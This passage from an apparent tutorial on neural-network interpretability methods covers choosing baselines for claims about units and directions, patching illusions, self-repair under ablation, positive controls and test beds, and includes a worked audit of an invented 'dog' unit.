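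A claim that the network uses the neuron *for pets* also requires unrelated behaviour to stay the same. Suppose ablating the neuron lowers accuracy on pets by 12 percentage points and on vehicles by 3, while random changes of the same size lower both by 3. The extra 9 points on pets support the claim. If accuracy on vehicles also fell by 12, the neuron would be important, but not for pets in particular. Researchers should report the two effects separately, because an intervention that does nothing can still score well on their average, as with the editing scores of frozen autoencoders.

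### Sensitive directions in GPT-2

A better baseline changed the conclusion of one study of GPT-2. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) wanted evidence about a model's features that didn't depend on a particular dataset. They reasoned that a network that packs many features into few dimensions must suppress small amounts of noise, so a change concentrated on a few features should affect the output sooner than an equally large change spread over many.

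One experiment moved a GPT-2 activation gradually towards a target and recorded how much the model's next-token predictions changed. The target was either a real activation from unrelated text or a random point drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Moving towards real activations changed the predictions after a shorter distance, as expected if real activations differ along directions the model uses.

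But moving towards a target also removes part of the original activation. Halfway from (10, 0) to (0, 10), the activation is (5, 5), so half of the original is gone. Some of the effect could come from this loss. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) avoided this loss by using the difference between two other activations as the direction. Real and random directions then both had less effect, and the gap between them almost disappeared. Heimersheim added a note to the original report that baseline effects might largely explain the gap. It remains unclear why the gap appeared, since both of the original directions subtracted the starting activation.

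Whether autoencoder latent directions look special also depends on the baseline. In layer 6 of GPT-2, the latent directions of all the autoencoders changed the model's predictions more than uniformly random directions did. Compared with random directions matched to the covariance, some autoencoders' latents had larger effects and others had smaller ones. These results are averages over about 2 million tokens, and Lee and Heimersheim found the pattern less clear in individual cases.

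### How patching can open a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that patching along a direction can change the answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Comparing against random directions may not reveal this problem.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 for pictures of pets and -1 for pictures of vehicles, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second is 0 for every picture, though a positive value would make the network answer "pet". Patching the first neuron's value from a dog picture's run into a truck picture's run doesn't change the answer. Patching the second neuron's value doesn't change it either, because that value is 0 in both runs.

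Now patch along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The dog's activation along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the truck's is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$, so the truck's activations become

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second neuron is now active and the network answers "pet". The patch, which is the only connection between the two neurons, used the difference between the pictures in the first neuron, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which affects the output but is otherwise dormant.

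Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, where the answer is "Mary". The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carried the order of the two names. This method adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. They searched separately among the neurons of layer 8 and in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

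| What they patched | Neurons of layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | -8% | 123.6% |

The direction among the neurons lost most of its effect once its disconnected part was removed. Patching the whole set of neurons did not work. It should have worked if those neurons carried the order of the names, unless different parts of the set cancelled out, which Makelov and colleagues considered unlikely. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also ran the search after replacing the weights of the layer-8 neurons with random ones, and still found a direction with a strong effect.

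### The reply from Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion" because activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a direction that the network uses can have a disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues illustrated this with a toy network from the original paper. For an input $x$, its three neurons have activations $x$, 0 and $x$, and its output is twice the second plus the third. The third neuron clearly carries the signal, but when they removed the disconnected part of that neuron's direction, patching kept only 20% of its effect. The test would therefore reject a direction that everyone agrees is real.

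The result depends on whether the remaining part of the direction, which is shorter than length 1, is rescaled to length 1. Rescaling restores the full effect. The illusory direction in the same network behaves similarly, keeping 40% of its effect without rescaling and all of it with rescaling. The test can't separate the two directions in this network with or without rescaling, because the output is a single number and only one direction affects it. The layer in GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons and up to 768 directions that affect its output, so the test can be more informative there.

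Wu and colleagues also pointed out that patching the direction among the layer-8 neurons changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they took as a failure to find anything. However, the patch did meaningfully reduce the model's confidence. GPT-2 typically favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in log-odds would bring that to roughly 6 to 1. The same percentage reduction would mean little if the model had barely preferred one name to begin with.

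Another criticism was that a second experiment, on factual recall, fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. This is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

The two groups disagree more about terminology than about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching changed the answer as intended about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time among the neurons. Neither group concludes that the layer-8 neurons carry the order of the names.

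### Alignments flexible enough to fit any network

Distributed alignment search looks for a linear direction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the search can also use nonlinear relationships in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as the order of two names, and trains a reversible map that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. The score is how often patching those coordinates produces the output that the algorithm predicts.

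If there is no limit on the map from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables, any network that solves a task can be proved to match any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes fairly mild conditions, such as that each layer preserves all the information about the input. In experiments, nonlinear maps scored 100% even on language models with random weights, which can't do the task, because the maps had learned to do it themselves.

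Linear maps followed the model's progress more closely and scored nearly perfectly only after full training. New data also helped expose the problem, since the learned map failed on test sentences with names absent from its training. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps if there is reason to think the model represents the variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, so restricting the maps to linear ones may exclude little.

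Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested the rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, which no competent model of English should follow. A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made the language model Pythia-1B behave as if it followed this rule. The map joined a direction that separates the genders to one that controls the verb, much as the diagonal joined the two neurons above. A nonsense rule like this makes a good null model because, if the search succeeds on it, success on a sensible rule is weak evidence that the network follows that rule.

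The same kind of map seemed to show where Llama-3.1-8B carries the one in two-digit addition. Removing the two dimensions it identified lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly depends on them. Removing random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 percentage points, so 98.8% is slightly lower than expected for a random pair. With only ten random pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.09.

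A successful patch therefore shows that changing those activations can control the output, but not that the network normally uses them to produce it. Researchers are less likely to confuse the two when they patch one neuron chosen in advance, because they don't have to train a map.

### Backup pathways

The opposite error is to conclude that a network doesn't use a neuron because removing it has no effect. Suppose two neurons respond to pets, and the network outputs "pet" if either is active. Removing one doesn't change the output, but removing both makes the network miss every pet.

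Networks can also appear to compensate for damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers, which move information between tokens, from a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. In one example, after they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the correct answer. Some later layers that normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and could have taught it to compensate.

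To measure compensation, researchers compare a component's direct contribution to the output with the total effect of removing it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a component directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2. The rest of the network compensates for the other 0.3.

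Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this apparent repair is already present before anyone removes anything. Some units constantly oppose another neuron in proportion to its signal, so when the signal disappears, their opposition does too. In their model, a later unit's contribution to the correct answer is

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes the two possible answers, and -1 when the neuron takes its value from a statement with the opposite answer. If the later unit's own contribution is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is -1.5, the unit contributes -1 in a normal run and 0.5 when $\lambda$ is 0. It appears to compensate for the lost signal, even though it follows the same rule in both runs.

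Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later units, 68 had a $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and $\gamma$ was negative for 52 of them. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at two intermediate values fairly well. The proportions may not hold for other units, because the team chose units whose output weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood. Their model also helps explain why ablation methods can give different results, since replacing a unit's activation with zero, its average or its value from another input corresponds to different values of $\lambda$.

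In the same experiments, replacing the values of one or two neurons with their values from the opposite statement cut each model's preference for the correct verdict by 53% to 57%. A few neurons can therefore matter more than the swaps by Huang and colleagues suggested.

If ablating the pet neuron has no effect, the researcher should measure its direct contribution and also ablate it together with other neurons that respond to pets. The baseline for the second test is ablating the same number of matched random neurons. If neither test shows an effect, but the same methods detect a neuron that the network is known to use, the network probably doesn't rely on the pet neuron for that task.

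## Choosing the baselines for a given claim, with a worked audit

A researcher rarely needs every baseline. If they claim only that a unit is active on photographs of dogs, they don't need untrained copies or ablations, because the claim isn't about training or how the network uses the unit. The table matches each kind of claim about a concept X to the comparison that could refute it.

| Claim | Baseline it must beat | What a failure means |
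|---|---|---|
| Active when X is present | Shuffled labels, with the whole search repeated for each shuffle | The match could be luck |
| Active only when X is present | A broad sample of inputs without X, including near misses | The unit also responds to something else, so the explanation should be broader or list both |
| Responds to X itself | Matched controls, and a model based on simple image properties or single words | The simpler property may be the better explanation |
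| This unit is special | As many random directions as there were units in the search | The layer may carry X, but no more along this unit than along others |
| Training produced it | The same search in untrained or randomized copies | The architecture and inputs are enough, though the unit may still respond to X |
| The network uses it | Equally large changes to other units and directions | There is no evidence of use, but other units may be compensating |

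### Starting with the cheapest tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several of these baselines cost a single run of the network or less. Sorted roughly by cost, they are:

1. **Recorded activations.** Shuffled labels, random directions and models of simple properties all reuse activations that the researcher already has.
2. **New inputs.** Running the network on near misses and matched controls is cheap, but finding good ones can take hours. Paying people to label them costs about two dollars per explanation with the sampling method from *Beyond Top Activations*.
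3. **Interventions.** The network has to process the test inputs again for the unit and for every comparison unit.
4. **Untrained copies.** Each copy has to process the whole dataset. If the unit is an autoencoder latent, each copy also needs its own autoencoder, which can make this by far the most expensive test.

The researcher should also try new inputs early because they often change the explanation, and the other tests then have to be repeated on the revised version.

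### An audit of a "dog" unit

The numbers in this example are invented. An image classifier has a layer of 2,000 units, and a researcher has 10,000 photographs, 200 of which show dogs. The researcher sets each unit's cutoff so that it is active on 200 photographs. Unit 412 matches "dog" best: 120 of the 200 photographs that activate it show dogs, so its IoU is 120/280, or 0.43. An unrelated unit would be active on about four dog photographs by chance, for an IoU of 4/396, or 0.01.

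That 0.01 is the score of a typical unrelated unit, but the researcher picked the best of 2,000. The fair comparison repeats the search:

| Best match for "dog" | Photographs shared with the label | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 412 | 120 | 0.43 |
| Any unit in 99 shuffles of the labels | 15 | 0.04 |
| Any direction in 20 random rotations of the layer | 45 | 0.13 |

The p-value is 0.01 against the 99 shuffles and 0.048 against the 20 rotations, the smallest values possible with that many draws. Chance doesn't explain the match, and the unit fits "dog" much better than arbitrary directions in its layer do.

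Next, the researcher fits a regression that predicts the unit's activation from the texture and colour of a photograph, using a separate set of photographs. The unit is active on 110 of the 200 photographs with the highest predictions, for an IoU of 0.38. "Dog" therefore explains the unit's activation barely better than texture and colour do. Of the 80 photographs without dogs that activate the unit, 64 show wolves, cats, foxes and similar animals, which is another reason to doubt the "dog" label.

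The unit might respond to dogs, to fur or to furry animals. To find out, the researcher collects 100 new photographs of each of several subjects, against similar backgrounds:

| Subject | Photographs that activate the unit |
|---|---|
| Dogs | 60 |
| Wolves | 57 |
| Cats | 51 |
| Monkeys | 18 |
| Hairless dogs | 16 |
| Fur coats | 11 |
| Tortoises and lizards | 3 |

A dog unit should be mostly inactive on wolves and cats. The gaps of 3 and 9 points are within the margin of error of about 14 points, so the unit may prefer dogs slightly or not at all. A fur unit should be active on the coats. The results fit "furry four-legged animal" best.

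The researcher chose this explanation after seeing the results, so its score has to come from new data. In a second set of 10,000 photographs, 330 show furry four-legged animals. The unit is active on 195 photographs, 180 of which show these animals, so the IoU is 180/345, or 0.52. The label "dog" again scores 0.43. The researcher repeats the searches with the new label. The best match has an IoU of 0.05 in the shuffles, 0.19 in the rotations and 0.12 in 20 untrained copies of the network.

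Finally, the researcher sets unit 412 to zero. Accuracy on dogs, cats and wolves falls by 0.3 percentage points. Zeroing 20 other units with similar activations, one at a time, lowers it by 0 to 0.6 points, so unit 412's effect is unremarkable.

The evidence allows this sentence:

> Unit 412 responds more to furry four-legged animals, including dogs, wolves and cats, than to fur alone. It is active on 55% of photographs that show such an animal, and we found no comparable unit in 20 untrained copies of the network.

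The 55% belongs in the sentence because a reader would otherwise assume that the unit detects nearly all such animals. The sentence makes no claim about whether the network uses the unit, because the ablation provided no evidence that it does.

### Positive controls

The ablation result may mean that the network does not use unit 412, or that the test cannot detect this kind of use. A positive control helps to tell these apart by applying the same test to a claim that the researcher knows to be true. If true claims also fail, the test cannot be used to reject any claim.

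A published benchmark has scored a perfect autoencoder below trained ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) created artificial activations from known features, trained 35 autoencoders on them, and built a perfect one by hand, whose latents had exactly the right directions and activations for the features it covered. One of the benchmark's measures, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is a man. It switches off the latents most associated with the irrelevant concept (here, gender) and measures how much of the bias disappears. At the standard setting, the perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the measure switched off 500 latents instead of ten, autoencoders that matched the true features better tended to score worse (the rank correlation was -0.64).

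The known effect should be about as strong as the one under test. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for finding patterns in DNA and RNA sequences, includes a control of this kind. It generates artificial labels from five real features, giving each a moderate effect, and checks that the analysis finds them. A separate run with shuffled labels should find nothing. A null result on the real data is informative only if the analysis found the five features in the control.

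*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how to use a positive control to interpret a disappointing result. The study labelled each autoencoder latent in small Pythia language models with the next token that was most overrepresented when the latent was active. A latent passed if its token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 null units, which included random directions and scrambled latents, failed, so the test seemed strict. The study then removed each latent's contribution and checked whether this harmed predictions of its token more than other predictions. The results supported the labels of 45% of the 405 latents it could test, compared with 0.5% of control latents with similar activity.

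The remaining 55% might be mislabelled, or the ablation test might have missed real effects. To estimate how often the test misses real effects, the study ablated directions chosen by gradient to influence the token. In the two setups with the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions. In the two with the larger model, ablating them often had the wrong effect, so the control was invalid there.

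If a test detects a share $s$ of true claims and wrongly supports a share $a$ of false ones, and it supports a share $o$ overall, the share of claims that are true is

$$\pi = \frac{o - a}{s - a}$$

In the smaller model, the test supported 40% of the latents and none of the controls. Missed effects would explain little of the shortfall, since correcting for them raises the share only to 0.40/0.90, or 44%. But this correction assumes the latents' effects are as easy to detect as those of directions chosen for their influence. If the latents' effects are weaker, the test misses more of them and the true share is higher than 44%. A second test, which activated latents where they are normally inactive, supported 65%.

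For unit 412, the researcher could ablate the direction that most raises the network's scores for dogs, cats and wolves, scaling the ablation so that it changes the layer's output as much as ablating the unit does. If accuracy still falls by only 0.3 points, the test is too weak to support any conclusion about the unit.

### Test beds with known answers

Positive controls require units whose function is known. The neurons in a classifier's final layer qualify, but they are an unusually easy case, so researchers have built artificial systems to test explanations on.

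*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham et al., 2023) provides more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions. Some imitate neurons that respond to a concept, such as road transport. The language model Vicuna is prompted to answer whether a word is associated with the concept, and the probability it gives to "yes" is the activation. The activation averaged 0.85 for words that people had listed for a concept and 0.08 for words listed for other concepts.

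The researchers had GPT-4 explain these artificial neurons without telling it the concept. A separate model then used each explanation to pick the matching word out of three. GPT-4 succeeded on 56% of the neurons when it chose its own test words, and on 89% when it was given ten words, two of them related to the concept. It tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which don't activate a neuron for *The New York Times*, so most of its misses came from not finding an input that activated the neuron. Across all function types, the best agent failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions.

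The scoring is also lenient towards explanations that are nearly right. In one example, GPT-4 explained the road transport neuron as "ground transportation vehicles", which includes trains, although the activation for "train" was only 0.13. A choice between "bus", "skiing" and "Athena" would not reveal that mistake, because the wrong options come from other functions.

FIND's functions have no internal parts to examine. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models. One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". In the compiled model, one coordinate is 1 if the current token is "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention layer averages it over the tokens so far. For the input "x a c x", this coordinate is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the average is 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5.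 A researcher can check whether a method labels the coordinate "the current token is x", and whether an intervention test detects that the model uses it.

Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones, because every variable has its own directions. *InterpBench* (2024) provides more realistic models by training ordinary transformers to imitate compiled ones. The training loss favors networks in which swapping a component's activations between two inputs has the same effect as swapping the corresponding variable in the program, and in which components outside the intended circuit don't affect the output. The benchmark has 85 networks of this kind and one based on a circuit in GPT-2.

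*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) added descriptions of 163 components in 84 of these networks. Each component is a whole attention head or a whole layer of neurons, so the results apply only indirectly to single units. Agents built on four language models had to form a hypothesis about each component and test it by intervening. The best agent chose the right one of five broad roles for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. The agents' written descriptions were worse, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually began with reasonable hypotheses but tested them poorly, because their plans were incomplete or their code failed to run.

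Errors on such benchmarks can also show whether a method is more likely to miss real connections or report false ones. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared three methods for finding the connections in InterpBench's circuits. Missed connections made up between 72% and 81% of their errors. With methods like these, failing to find a connection is much weaker evidence than finding one.

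Test beds for autoencoder latents are newer. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from known features, some of which are correlated or nested, like "animal" and "dog". Chanin's audit used a version with 16,384 features. The sparse language model built by Korznikov and colleagues provides a test bed that uses real text. They also tried to recover its neurons with a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the output from itself. The transcoder came closer than the autoencoder, with an average cosine of 0.71 compared with 0.47. The neurons' vectors are known exactly, but their meanings come from explanations that could be wrong.

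Good test beds are hard to build. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 tasks to InterpBench. In 21 cases the trained network failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, and one program took too long to compile. The remaining tasks are presumably those that are easy to train, which may also make them easy to explain. Published findings about real networks can be used instead, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that a language model may have memorized them and that the published explanation may be incomplete. Khan and colleagues left out the tasks based on the GPT-2 circuit because of the memorization risk.

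A researcher can measure how often an audit rejects true claims by running the whole procedure on units from a test bed, each paired with its correct explanation. If the audit rejects 12 of 50, it rejects about 24% of true claims. The researcher should also run it with slightly wrong explanations, such as "transport" for "road transport", because an audit that accepts everything would never reject a true claim. Testing only a few units gives an imprecise estimate. If the audit rejects none of 20 correct explanations, its real rate of rejecting true claims could still be as high as 14%.

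### How strict to be

A researcher looking for ideas can tolerate many false leads. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. Enkhbayar aimed for an error rate that allows about 13 false discoveries in a list of 129 latents. Such a list is a good place to start reading examples, but anyone who publishes a claim about one latent from it needs evidence about that latent in particular.

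Exploration becomes a problem when researchers test a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that researchers often scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses as they go, which makes ordinary estimates misleading. It proposes error bounds that stay valid however often researchers check the results. Testing on fresh data, like the second set of photographs in the audit, is simpler if enough data are available.

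Adding baselines makes it harder for true claims to pass. Suppose each of six tests detects a true claim 90% of the time. If the tests are independent, only $0.9^6$, or 53%, of true claims pass all six. If each test's detection rate is 80%, only 26% pass. Tests that use the same data tend to fail together, so the real loss is usually smaller, but it can still be large.

Researchers can limit this loss by choosing the baselines from the wording of the claim before seeing any results. They don't need a Bonferroni correction across the baselines if the claim requires the neuron to beat all of them. If even one null model is true, the neuron has at most a 5% chance of beating it at the 5% level, and requiring the neuron to beat the others too cannot raise that chance. The search over units and labels still needs its own correction.

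When several explanations survive every test, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. Unit 412 might equally well respond to "furry animals standing on four legs" or to "furry animals with a muzzle", since the matched photographs don't separate the two.

A baseline can also match or beat the proposed concept because it is a good explanation of the unit. If a lookup table of single words predicts a unit's activations almost perfectly, the claim that it is a "reasoning" unit fails, but the researcher now understands the unit well. This applies only if the baseline is simple enough for people to see from it what the unit responds to. If the fur coats had activated unit 412 as often as the dogs did, relabeling it "fur" would have been the right response and a good result.
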